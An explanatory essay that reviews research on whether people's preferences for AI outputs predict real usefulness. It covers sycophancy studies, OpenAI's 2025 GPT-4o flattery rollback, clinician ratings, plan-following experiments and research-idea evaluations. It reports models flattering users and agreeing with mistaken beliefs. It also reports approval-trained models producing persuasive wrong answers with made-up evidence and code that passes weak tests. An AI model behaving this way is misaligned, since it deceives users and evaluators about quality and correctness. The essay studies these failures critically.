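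An earlier part of the study suggests how such misjudgements happen. Hosking and colleagues gave raters some answers that belonged to a different request. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, even though the mismatch didn't affect whether the facts were right. They had apparently let a general impression of each answer influence their ratings of specific qualities. The models in the study, such as Falcon and Llama 2, are long out of date, but the finding is mainly about readers, who have changed much less.

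### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to seek approval in unwanted ways, for example by confirming a mistaken belief. To find its origin, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which Anthropic's crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful answer. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected the choice. No single feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the features with the strongest effect, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

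Agreeing with users is often correct, however, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *From Preference Data to Personalization* when they tested again, on three datasets, whether people prefer agreeable answers. A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena votes and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collected choices from people in five countries to study differences in values.

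Much of this was a preference for agreement with valid claims. For invalid claims about morals or personal relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the way each project collected its votes may explain this difference. Chatbot Arena voters rate answers to their own prompts, so someone who complains about a friend is voting on whether the model takes their side.

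People also like agreement in experiments with newer systems. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of sycophantic answers 9% higher, both in imagined situations and in live conversations. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system without knowing which was which. When they chose one to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic system, compared with the third expected by chance. In the same research, people assigned to a sycophantic system became less satisfied with their real social lives, an effect that ratings of single answers would not have detected.

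People like flattery only up to a point. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), researchers wrote answers that ranged from critical to extremely flattering, and ratings rose with mild validation but fell when it became strong. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Users rated their satisfaction at 4.41 for the ordinary version of an AI and 3.76 for a version set up to be objective. No version scored higher than the ordinary one, including two designed to flatter, but the ordinary version was already quite sycophantic on the researchers' benchmarks. A developer who trained for the highest ratings would therefore probably end up with a mildly flattering model, which is harder to notice than an extremely flattering one.

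### Does preference training make wrong answers more convincing?

Wen and colleagues tested whether training a model on human approval teaches it to convince people that wrong answers are right. In one task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In another, a model wrote short programs. People then judged the output without knowing whether it came from before or after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the story. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

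| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, with a reward model trained for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, with a reward for passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

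Training made the models hardly any more accurate. Afterwards, their wrong answers to reading questions had more consistent arguments and more convincing made-up evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly more time on these programs than on those written before training, so they weren't being lazy.

But the experiment had serious faults. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the code cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the right answer in 86–88% of cases. The reward model received no story at all. Training could therefore reward almost nothing except better arguments. When they supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, its accuracy rose from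 49% to 72% during training.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers, who say that many companies also cut long inputs. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. Some raters fit that description, such as someone voting on the summary of a report they haven't read. But the original paper presented its set-up as standard practice and didn't mention these restrictions.

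The critics re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the part with human evaluators, so nobody knows how convincing the corrected model's remaining errors would be. They also found shortened inputs in roughly a third of the programming cases, but doubt that this explains most of the effect there. On balance, Wen and colleagues have shown what can happen when a model trains against a judge who cannot check its answers, but not that ordinary preference training has this effect when the judge can check them.

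### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The usual pre-release tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and chose to trust the users' reactions over the testers' impressions.

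Those users had taken part in an A/B test, a randomised trial of the new version against the old one. The trial was well designed, but it didn't prevent the mistake because it measured approval, through clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and approval was what training had rewarded. A test can only catch this kind of error if it measures something that the training didn't reward.

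OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of, but it still relies on what users report. OpenAI published no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much users' feedback clicks contributed to the flattery compared with the other changes.

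### Do experts rate better?

Doctors should notice dangerous medical answers that ordinary users may miss. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues analysed 18,685 comparisons by 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries. The clinicians chose between answers from 13 models without knowing which model had written each one. They also rated answers for harmlessness and accuracy from −2 to +2, where a negative score means a clinically significant failure. A fuller version of the study, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), has 26,804 comparisons.

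The clinicians' favourite model, GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings. Gemini 2.5 Flash came second and failed in 7.2%. Their Bradley–Terry scores were 0.82 and 0.73, which means that the favourite would win only about 52% of direct comparisons, a tiny advantage next to the difference in failures. Across the 12 models with published scores, the correlation between preference and harmlessness failures works out at about −0.06, so the ranking is almost no guide to safety. (A chart in the paper gives −0.61, which doesn't match the scores in its table.)

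The comparison between models is not entirely fair, because they didn't all answer the same questions. Some had to interpret images of heart traces, and about 90% of those answers failed. This difference could distort the overall correlation, but it doesn't explain the poor performance of GPT-OSS 120B, which had no image questions.

For a cleaner test, Elhassan and colleagues compared each clinician's vote with the same clinician's ratings of the two answers, across 5,168 comparisons. Clinicians chose the answer they had rated as more harmful in 4.0% of votes, and the one they had rated as less accurate in 2.1%. In another 42%, they rated the two answers as equally harmless. When they rated one answer as less harmful, they chose it about 93% of the time.

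Clinicians rarely vote against their own judgement of safety, but their votes produce a ranking that barely reflects it. This is partly because a vote only compares two answers. If both are dangerous, one still wins, and the vote doesn't record that a doctor would have rejected both. Other qualities decide the vote when the answers are equally safe. Elhassan and colleagues found that length, clarity and completeness predicted votes slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. They call these surface features, though completeness can also affect safety, because a medical answer that leaves out a warning sign is unsafe.

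They propose reversing a vote whenever the clinician rated the losing answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy, then recalculating the ranking. This changes the rank of several models, but when both answers are unsafe, one still wins. Publishing the failure rates for each medical specialty is more informative. These rates still come from people rating the answers they read, and the study did not follow any patients.

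### Ways to improve ratings

One common correction is statistical. Evaluators add the difference in length or formatting to the Bradley–Terry formula and estimate its effect separately:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + b × extra length of A))

Suppose A wins 60% of votes against B, a gap of 0.41 in log-odds, and A's longer answers account for 0.30 of it. The remaining 0.11 means A would win about 53% of votes if both wrote at the same length. This correction stops a developer from climbing a leaderboard by padding answers. But the formula treats a useful extra step and a useless extra paragraph alike, so it can also penalise a model for being thorough. It also corrects only for features that someone has measured, so a correction based on word count will not detect a false claim stated confidently.

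Another possible remedy is to use better raters, and Hosking and colleagues recommend a selected group who are trained and given incentives. But the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study had relevant experience and were paid for accuracy, and they still approved many wrong answers. Raters may need enough time and a way to check the facts as much as they need expertise.

Detailed marking criteria also help, up to a point. In Hosking and colleagues' study, people who first checked an answer for specific errors gave overall scores that reflected those errors more closely. However, the crowdworkers who missed most of the false statements in confident answers were using the same kind of checklist. Criteria direct raters' attention, but raters still need the knowledge to spot a mistake. Criteria can also introduce bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with a model judge in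 place of human raters. The trained model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when the judge's criteria stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness than when they played those values down.

Finally, knowing what people like is useful in itself. OpenAI still considers a thumbs-down useful because it usually means that something went wrong. A correct answer doesn't help readers who find it too tedious to finish, and a birthday poem is mainly meant to please its reader. A reader's pleasure in a repair manual or a treatment plan is at best a sign that the text might work, and researchers can test whether it does by having people follow it.

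## Do the instructions people prefer help them finish the task?

Staff in intensive-care units for newborn babies monitor each baby's heart rate, temperature, blood pressure and oxygen level as lines on a screen. *A comparison of graphical and textual presentations of time series data* (Law, Freer and colleagues, 2005) tested whether written summaries would lead to better decisions. Forty doctors and nurses viewed medical scenarios, half shown as graphs and half described in text written by two human experts, and chose appropriate actions from a list of 18. They chose more of the appropriate actions after reading the text, and were just as fast. Most still said they preferred the graphs, perhaps out of habit.

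*When a Graph is Poorer Than 100 Words* (van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues, 2008), a follow-up with 35 staff, added summaries written by a computer program. The score for each decision was the share of the appropriate actions that a person picked minus the share of the inappropriate ones. For example, picking 1 of 2 appropriate actions and 2 of 13 inappropriate ones would score 1/2 − 2/13 ≈ 0.35. The average was 0.39 with the experts' text, 0.34 with the computer's text and 0.33 with graphs, so the experts' summaries helped again, but the computer's were no better than the graphs. A later review of 20 studies, *Association of Data Integration Technologies With Intensive Care Clinician Performance*, also found no improvement from computer-written summaries.

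The experts' text had an advantage in the follow-up. The three clinicians who wrote it also decided which actions counted as appropriate. They tried to keep medical interpretation out, but their choice of what to mention may still have pointed readers towards those actions. They also left out false readings, such as those from a probe that had fallen off, while people using the graphs had to recognise these themselves.

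The staff in Law and colleagues' study gave an opinion about graphs and text in general. To find out whether people can pick the more useful of two particular texts, researchers need many pairs of texts, a vote on each pair, and a record of how well people do the task with each text.

### How the Planorama experiment worked

Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, collected all of this for plans written by language models. They built a website called Planorama, where 126 people answered 300 questions. Half were school-level maths problems, and half were trivia questions that require several facts, such as who built the castle named after the city where a certain author studied. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, each wrote two plans for about a quarter of the questions. A typical plan had three steps. The researchers told the models not to reveal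 the answer or any intermediate result.

Most participants began each question by looking at both plans and choosing the one they expected to help them answer more quickly and accurately. This is a judgement before use, in which a person predicts how useful an output will be before attempting the task. The website then gave them one of the two plans at random, regardless of their choice. They had three minutes to follow it one step at a time, using a calculator for maths or a Wikipedia search for trivia. Balepur and colleagues recorded whether the first answer was right and how long the person took.

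The 12 fastest and most accurate participants each won $50, which gave people a reason to try. In total, participants used the plans 4,388 times and made 5,584 comparisons. A third of them weren't asked to make any comparisons and did about as well as the rest, so making comparisons doesn't seem to have affected performance.

The experiment is less informative about whether a plan is better than no plan. Participants could write their own plan instead, and those who did were generally slower and less accurate. But they chose to work without the model's help, so they may have differed from the others in skill or confidence.

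### Separating the plan from the person

Only seven or so people used each plan, so a plan could look good because it happened to go to able people. To correct for this, Balepur and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of exam questions and the skill of candidates together. In Planorama, each exam item is a question combined with one of its plans. The chance that a person answers it correctly is:

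P(correct) = sigmoid(γ(θ − β)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here θ is the person's skill, β is the item's difficulty, and γ sets how sharply the chance of success changes with skill. When γ is 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula used for ranking chatbots, with a person and an item in place of the two chatbots.

If γ is 1, a person with a skill of 0.5 has a 62% chance of answering a question correctly with a plan that gives it a difficulty of 0, and a 38% chance with a plan that gives it a difficulty of 1. Because the question is the same, the difference comes from the plans, and the plan with the lower difficulty counts as more helpful.

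Raw success rates could make the harder plan look better. A person with a skill of 2 would succeed 73% of the time with the harder plan, while the less skilled person would succeed 62% of the time with the easier one. The model corrects for this by estimating each person's skill from all the questions they answered.

A second formula does the same for time, predicting that people take longer when difficulty exceeds skill. It uses only correct answers, because a slow wrong answer could reflect either confusion or persistence. Both formulas depend on the same β, so the final label reflects both accuracy and speed.

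The model allows γ to be negative, in which case a lower β would mean a lower chance of success. This oddity probably didn't affect the conclusions much, since Balepur and colleagues got similar results when they ranked the plans by plain averages of accuracy and time.

### How often each proxy picked the more helpful plan

Balepur and colleagues compared the more helpful plan in each pair with the choices of several proxies. The first was the participants' majority vote. The second was GPT-4o as a judge, which read both plans and predicted which would help a person more. The third was GPT-4o as an agent, which followed each plan using a calculator or search tool, and the researchers recorded which plan gave better results. The last was a set of six reward models, which scored the plans.

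| Proxy | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' preferences | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o agent's own results | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| Six reward models | 51.3% to 60.0% | 50.7% to 53.3% |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Each percentage comes from 150 questions and has a margin of error of about 8 points either side, so the participants' votes could be no better than guessing. The same is true of both subjects combined, where they were right 53.8% of the time, with a margin of about 6 points. The judge's lead over the participants in maths could also be luck. The agent's 62.7% in trivia is the clearest result above chance.

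The reward models were better at predicting which plans people liked than which plans helped them, as one would expect from their training. One of them, Skywork, matched participants' preferences on 66.7% of maths questions but picked the more helpful plan on only 51.3%.

More surprisingly, the reward models agreed with the agent's results on only 35% to 43% of questions, which is worse than chance, so a developer would have done better choosing plans for this agent at random. In trivia, length may be part of the reason. The reward models and the GPT-4o judge tended to favour plans with more steps, but the agent did worse with them, perhaps partly because extra steps take time. In maths, the number of steps made no clear difference, so something else must explain the result there.

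### How reliable are the labels?

All these percentages depend on the "more helpful" label being correct, but that label comes from very few people. The total number of uses works out at 7.3 per plan, while an appendix table gives averages of 9.0 for maths and 7.9 for trivia. Either way, one person's bad luck can affect the label. For one trivia question, a participant followed a plan's advice to look everything up in one search and landed on an irrelevant page, which counted against the plan.

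Suppose people's true success rate is 90% with one plan and 75% with the other. If seven people of equal skill try each plan, the better plan will have the higher observed success rate only about 76% of the time, counting ties as half. Data on speed would improve this a little, but the true success rates in many real pairs probably differed by less than 15 points.

Errors in the labels lower the score of every proxy, even a perfect one. If 75% of the labels are right, a proxy that always picks the truly better plan will agree with them 75% of the time. For other proxies, provided that their errors are unrelated to those in the labels, the true accuracy is:

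true accuracy = (agreement − 0.25) / 0.50

By this formula, the participants' preferences would be right 54% of the time in maths and 61% in trivia, and the agent's results 65% and 75%. These figures are only an illustration, because nobody knows the real error rate, but they suggest that Balepur and colleagues are too harsh on the agent when they call all the proxies near random. The participants' preferences remain a weak proxy even after the correction.

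The appendix reports several checks on the labels, but none resolves this objection. The researchers ran the estimation five times, and every run identified the same plan in each pair as more helpful. But all five runs used the same answers from the same people, so this agreement shows only that the calculation was stable. New participants might produce different labels. Labels based on accuracy alone or time alone led to the same conclusion, but they depend on the same small groups. A better test would split each plan's users in half and check how often the results from the two halves favoured the same plan.

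Balepur and colleagues also report that accuracy and speed differed clearly between the better and worse plans in each pair. However, they had used those same results to decide which plan was better, which creates a gap even where there is no real difference. If two plans were identical and 85% of people succeeded with each, the success rates of two groups of seven people would still differ by about 14 percentage points on average.

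### Do people know what suits them?

People who are poor at predicting which instructions help others might still be good at predicting which ones help themselves. Someone who finds long instructions irritating may do better with a short plan, even if most people don't. If so, developers could solve much of the problem by learning each user's preferences.

Planorama directly tested whether preferred plans help by randomly giving people either the plan they had chosen or the one they had rejected. People were about as accurate and as fast with either plan, on both maths and trivia.

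This is the strongest evidence in the study because it doesn't depend on the uncertain labels and combines results from hundreds of uses in each subject, rather than about seven per plan. By a rough calculation, if choosing well had raised accuracy by five or six points, the difference would probably have been detectable.

People may still be able to recognise a bad plan. The participants got roughly 85% of their answers right at the first try, so in many pairs both plans must have worked well, and choosing the better one could make little difference. As a test of attention, the researchers included some comparisons in which one plan was clearly wrong, and they excluded only seven people for failing this or a similar check. People's votes may therefore be good enough to reject a hopeless plan, yet nearly useless for choosing between two competent ones. Developers often need to choose between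 competent outputs, because their models already produce competent text most of the time.

### What people looked for and what they missed

To see what people based their preferences on, Balepur and colleagues measured five features of each plan: the number of steps, the words per step, the overlap with the wording of the question, the variety of vocabulary and a standard readability score. Together these explained 12% of the variation in participants' preferences in maths and 14% in trivia. For the reward models and the GPT-4o judge, they explained 37% and 58%. They explained none of the variation in how much the plans helped people with maths, and only 5% in trivia.

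Participants preferred shorter plans. For each step a plan had beyond its rival, its share of the vote was about 12 percentage points lower in maths and 8 points lower in trivia. People who rate chatbots prefer longer answers, and a likely reason for the difference is that these participants knew they would have to carry out the steps. Their preference was partly justified, since shorter plans did help with trivia. The evidence that simple features cannot predict which plans help is weaker than it looks, because the measure of help is noisy and no feature can predict random noise.

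The researchers then read the 129 questions on which most participants had preferred the less helpful plan. One was about a basketball player who scored 345 points in 15 games, with four free throws and five two-point shots in every game. The question was how many three-point shots she averaged per game. Most participants chose a plan that uses season totals. It subtracts 60 points for free throws and 150 for two-pointers, which leaves 135 points, or 45 three-pointers, and then divides by 15 games to get 3. The other plan first divides 345 by 15 to get 23 points per game. It then subtracts 4 points for free throws and 10 for two-pointers, which leaves 9 points, or 3 three-pointers.

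Both plans are correct, but with the popular plan only 30% of people got the right answer on the first try, compared with 100% with the other. Balepur and colleagues think participants chose the more familiar plan, since a common rule for averages is to add everything up before dividing. The popular plan involves larger numbers, which give people more chances to make a mistake.

One trivia question involved the notable works of the film director Andrew Stanton. One plan told people to find his major films, and the other told them to find his biggest box office hit. Participants preferred the second plan, perhaps because it sounded more specific. But when five of them typed "biggest box office hit" into the search tool, they got the page for *John Carter*, a famous flop. Accuracy was 67% with the preferred plan and 100% with the other. To tell which plan would work better, a reader would have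 had to guess how a search engine would respond to each phrase.

Such problems are hard to find by checking whether a plan is correct. Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts by people and by the GPT-4o agent, all using some of the least helpful plans. In most of them, the plan's steps were right but the person or agent carried them out badly. For example, one plan correctly told people to multiply the number of letters in "Jessica" by the price of a bracelet, but one participant counted six letters instead of seven.

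Anyone can miscount, so some of these failures reflect bad luck more than a bad plan. But the basketball question shows that a plan can also make mistakes more or less likely. A fact-checker would approve both basketball plans, and the difference between them would appear only when people did the sums.

AI agents also struggle to carry out plans, even with newer models. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote a plan and then tried to carry it out in an ordinary loop of acting and observing. On three of four benchmarks, they kept to the plan's structure in only 22% to 45% of attempts. With software that enforced the structure, success rose from 48% to 92% on a set of simulated household tasks, and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified. Some of that gain may have come from a version of the software that tries several plans and keeps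 the most promising attempt. Still, a judge who reads only the plan cannot know whether the agent will follow it.

### Beyond three-minute questions

Planorama's tasks were artificial in some ways. The plans came from 2024 models, and the researchers had selected questions that GPT-4o got wrong without a plan. Today's models could answer most of them, and a real user would want the answer rather than a plan written to leave it out. Plans matter more when people have to do the work themselves, as in a repair or a laboratory procedure. These tasks take far longer than three minutes, and mistakes in them have worse consequences.

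People's views of how much a model helps them may change with longer use. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared beginners who had language models for laboratory tasks with beginners who had only the internet. Between the second and eighth weeks, those with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while the others became more convinced that a model would have helped. The two groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the work wasn't simply harder for one of them. Both named YouTube as their most helpful source.

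Participants got usable step-by-step instructions from the models for growing cells, but they struggled to get what they needed for molecular cloning, where a model had to analyse DNA sequences and recommend particular fragments and chemicals. The participants' changes in belief are opinions rather than task outcomes, but they suggest that people who judge a model's help without having used it may be too optimistic, especially about work that depends on exact details.

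### Memory aids that students liked

A year before Planorama, some of the same researchers had compared what people prefer with what helps them learn. In *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2024) studied memory aids that link a new word to a simpler one that sounds similar. For example, "benevolent" sounds like "benefit", and a boss who gives employees benefits is kind.

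Over three months, 45 students used a flashcard app to learn difficult English words for a graduate admissions exam. When a student got a definition wrong, the app showed one of two memory aids that a language model had written, and the student rated it from 1 to 5. The app then counted how many turns the student needed to get the definition right. When a student got a definition right, the app showed both memory aids and asked which would help more in learning the word.

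The researchers counted how often these measures favoured the same memory aid, leaving out ties:

| Measures compared | Agreement | Pairs of memory aids |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 67.5% | 80 |
| Ratings and speed of learning | 50.7% | 73 |
| Choices and speed of learning | 40.7% | 59 |

With only 59 pairs, the 40.7% has a margin of error of almost 13 points either side, so students may have tended to choose the worse memory aid, or the result could be due to chance. The "better for learning" label is also even less certain than Planorama's, because each pair had only three or four labels of each kind on average.

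Individual students did no better at predicting their own learning. If they could tell which memory aids worked for them, they should have needed fewer turns with the aids they rated highly. The correlation between ratings and turns would then have been strongly negative, but it was −0.06. However, students often needed only one or two turns, so there was little variation for their ratings to predict.

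Another weakness was that the app asked students to choose between memory aids only after they had answered correctly, so they were in effect predicting what would help someone who still had to learn the word. The learning measure was also limited to short-term recall.

Even so, the study gives a good reason to keep asking people what they think. One memory aid linked "obtuse" to "abuse" and implied that people who suffer abuse are slow to understand. The student who used it learned the word in a single turn, so it succeeded by the learning measure. It also got the lowest possible rating and no votes. One student's result doesn't prove that the aid worked, but a system trained only to speed up learning could easily produce more like it.

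Balepur and colleagues therefore trained a model on a score that combined ratings, choices and learning, and compared it with a model trained only on choices. GPT-4 judged the first model's memory aids better in 28% of cases and the second's better in 18%, and the rest were ties. The first model also had 129 more training examples, most of them pairs that had tied on students' choices but not on the combined score. GPT-4 judged only which memory aid looked better, and no students studied with the first model's aids, so it is unknown whether those aids help students learn faster.

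## Research ideas rated before and after they are carried out

Reviewers of a research proposal have to predict how well it will work, much as the Planorama participants did with plans, but checking the prediction takes months instead of three minutes. A Stanford team checked such predictions in two linked studies of ideas for research on language models.

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited 104 language-technology researchers to write ideas, review them or do both. Forty-nine each spent an average of 5.5 hours proposing a new way of prompting a language model, on one of seven topics such as mathematics or social bias. A program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet read papers on the same topics and wrote 4,000 rough ideas for each topic, of which only about 200 were distinct. The study used 49 ideas that the program had ranked highly and 49 that Si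 had picked by hand from the program's output, and some ideas were in both sets.

All the proposals followed one template, and a language model rewrote them in one style. In a small check, experts trying to tell human from model ideas were right half the time. Seventy-nine reviewers then scored the ideas from 1 to 10 without knowing their source. The two sets of model ideas averaged 5.6 and 5.8 for novelty, compared with 4.9 for the experts' ideas, a statistically significant difference. Reviewers rated the model's ideas slightly less feasible, but that difference could be due to chance.

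The reviewers' overall scores correlated only weakly with feasibility (0.10), compared with 0.73 for novelty and 0.85 for excitement. The reviewers also often disagreed with each other. Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, and the other half agreed with this sorting only 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

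In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the first study. Each researcher named preferred topics and was randomly assigned an idea on one of them. Nineteen got an idea from a person and 24 got one from a model. They had three months, and could change details of the experiments but not the method. After an average of 103 hours' work, each submitted their code and a short paper. Fifty-eight reviewers, who again did not know whether the ideas came from people or a model, scored the results.

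| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas fell significantly further than the human ideas on all four scores, by between 1.0 and 1.8 points. They lost their early lead, and the human ideas finished ahead on every score. With so few projects, that lead could be due to chance. It is statistically significant on every score except novelty if each of the 181 reviews counts as separate evidence, but reviews of the same project are not independent, so the more cautious analysis is better.

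### What reviewers learned from the results

Before the ideas were carried out, the effectiveness score was a prediction, and reviewers often assumed that the experiments would succeed. One wrote that a model's idea for reducing bias would make a solid paper if it worked, but might not work at all. Afterwards, reviewers could see the results, and one gave a low overall score to a model idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" because it did little better than simply prompting for empathy.

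Reviewers also became stricter about the experiments. They complained about missing comparisons, unusual measures and high computing costs, which they had rarely mentioned before. They could have spotted some of these problems earlier, since every proposal included a step-by-step experiment plan.

Some of the most attractive parts of the model's ideas were too expensive to carry out. "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting" proposed having native speakers and cultural experts rate the outputs, which an early reviewer thought could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea used a model judge instead, to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human ratings. Researchers dropped human evaluations in this way from six of the model's ideas and from none of the human ideas. A laboratory with more money might have kept the ratings, but the instructions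 had asked for ideas that could be finished in three months. When Si and colleagues left these six ideas out, the scores of the model's ideas still fell significantly further than those of the human ideas.

### Would the high scores have fallen anyway?

A very high score is often partly due to luck, such as getting generous reviewers, so a second measurement tends to be lower even if nothing has changed. This is called regression to the mean. Clifton and Clifton (2019) show in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* that comparing changes in scores does not remove the problem, because a group that happens to start too high will also appear to fall too far.

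The second study shows signs of this. The 24 model ideas that people carried out had averaged 6.00 for effectiveness beforehand, compared with 5.48 and 5.57 for the first study's two full sets of model ideas. The 19 human ideas had averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 for their full set. Participants received their ideas at random, so these differences are probably mostly luck.

A rough correction is to use the full sets' averages as the starting points. The extra drop in scores for the model's ideas then shrinks from 1.8 points to about 1.1 for effectiveness, and from 1.8 to between 1.2 and 1.5 for excitement. For novelty it stays at about 1. Regression to the mean may therefore explain about 40% of the result for effectiveness, but it doesn't explain the whole pattern.

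Clifton and Clifton recommend comparing the final scores while allowing for the starting scores:

score after = a + b × score before + c × group

Here c is the difference between the groups' later scores for ideas with the same earlier score. In this study the earlier and later scores were almost unrelated, so b would be near zero and c would be close to the unadjusted difference in later scores. The human ideas scored 0.6 points higher for excitement and 0.7 higher for effectiveness, but both differences could be due to chance. This method would probably not show that the experts had better ideas.

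Comparing how far the ratings fell is still informative, because it suggests that a model's ideas look better in proposals, relative to people's, than they turn out to be. The model's ideas led in novelty in the full sets of 49, so the lead did not result from which ideas people carried out, and it was gone once the projects were finished.

The correlation between an idea's score before and after execution, reported in an appendix, ranged from −0.32 to 0.17 for the model's ideas and from −0.08 to 0.21 for the human ones, depending on which score was compared. These are the most worrying figures for anyone who uses ratings to choose between proposals. However, with so few projects, each figure has a margin of error of at least ±0.4, and disagreement among reviewers pulls correlations towards zero, so the early scores may have some predictive value.

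*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) avoids one of these difficulties by using benchmark results instead of reviews as the outcome. Human experts predicted which idea in each pair had performed better. In language technology, they were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance. A version of GPT-4.1 trained for this task and given a tool for finding related papers was right 64.4% of the time.

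### Other possible explanations

Of the 66 people who began a project, 23 did not finish. Only one of them stopped because of the idea, which was too vague to carry out, so selective dropout probably did not bias the comparison much. Those who completed projects based on human ideas spent 113 hours on average, compared with 94 for the model's ideas, and the extra work may have helped. However, reviewers saw no difference in code quality or in how faithfully the projects followed the proposals.

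Participants made about three changes to each idea, whether a person or the model had written it. Thane, a commenter on an internet forum, argues that even small changes take good research judgement, so the participants may have rescued some of the model's ideas. One participant, for example, had to drop a set of test questions that did not exist. If Thane is right, the model's ideas would have done even worse without human help.

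The second group of reviewers may have been harsher than the first, but that would lower the scores of both kinds of idea, so comparing how far each fell largely removes the effect. The second review form also asked for an overall score by the standards of a short conference paper, which may be why the human ideas' overall score fell by 0.6 points while their other scores barely changed.

Thane also points out that both groups did badly in absolute terms. Neither group's overall score averaged above 4, which means rejection by a major conference. The experts probably didn't submit their best ideas. Thirty-seven of the 49 had thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in about the top 43% of their past ideas. The study therefore compares a 2024 model's ideas with experts' ordinary ones.

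The scores given after the ideas were carried out are still opinions. The effectiveness score comes closest to a task outcome because it depends on whether the method beat the alternatives in an experiment. The excitement score is a guess about future influence. Several participants later developed their projects into papers, but the study did not track whether other researchers took up any of the methods.

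### Running the experiments automatically

Paying people to spend 100 hours on each idea is too expensive for routine evaluation. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which a language model writes the code for each idea and a computer cluster runs the experiment. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 84% of its own ideas to run on one task and 90% on another.

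The researchers then used the results to guide a search. In each round, a model saw how earlier ideas had performed and proposed both variations on the successful ones and completely new ones. Within ten rounds, the search had clearly beaten the standard methods:

| Task | Standard method | Best result from the search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a small model to solve maths problems (accuracy) | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
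| Train a small language model to a set standard (time) | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human result for maths comes from a graduate course at Stanford, and the human result for training time comes from a public leaderboard. The models therefore matched good students in maths but were far behind specialists in training time. The 69.4% is the highest of hundreds of scores on the same test questions and would probably drop a little on new ones, but a gain of 21 points is much too large to be only luck.

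Most of the benefit came from finding the few good ideas among many bad ones. On the maths task, ideas that involved a new algorithm averaged between 44.5% and 46.5%, depending on the model, worse than the standard method. One sensible-sounding idea was to work out which words in a question had contributed most to a correct answer and strengthen the training on those words. It scored 45.2%. Another, which kept a running store of facts and intermediate results, scored 58.0%. That difference would be hard to predict from the descriptions.

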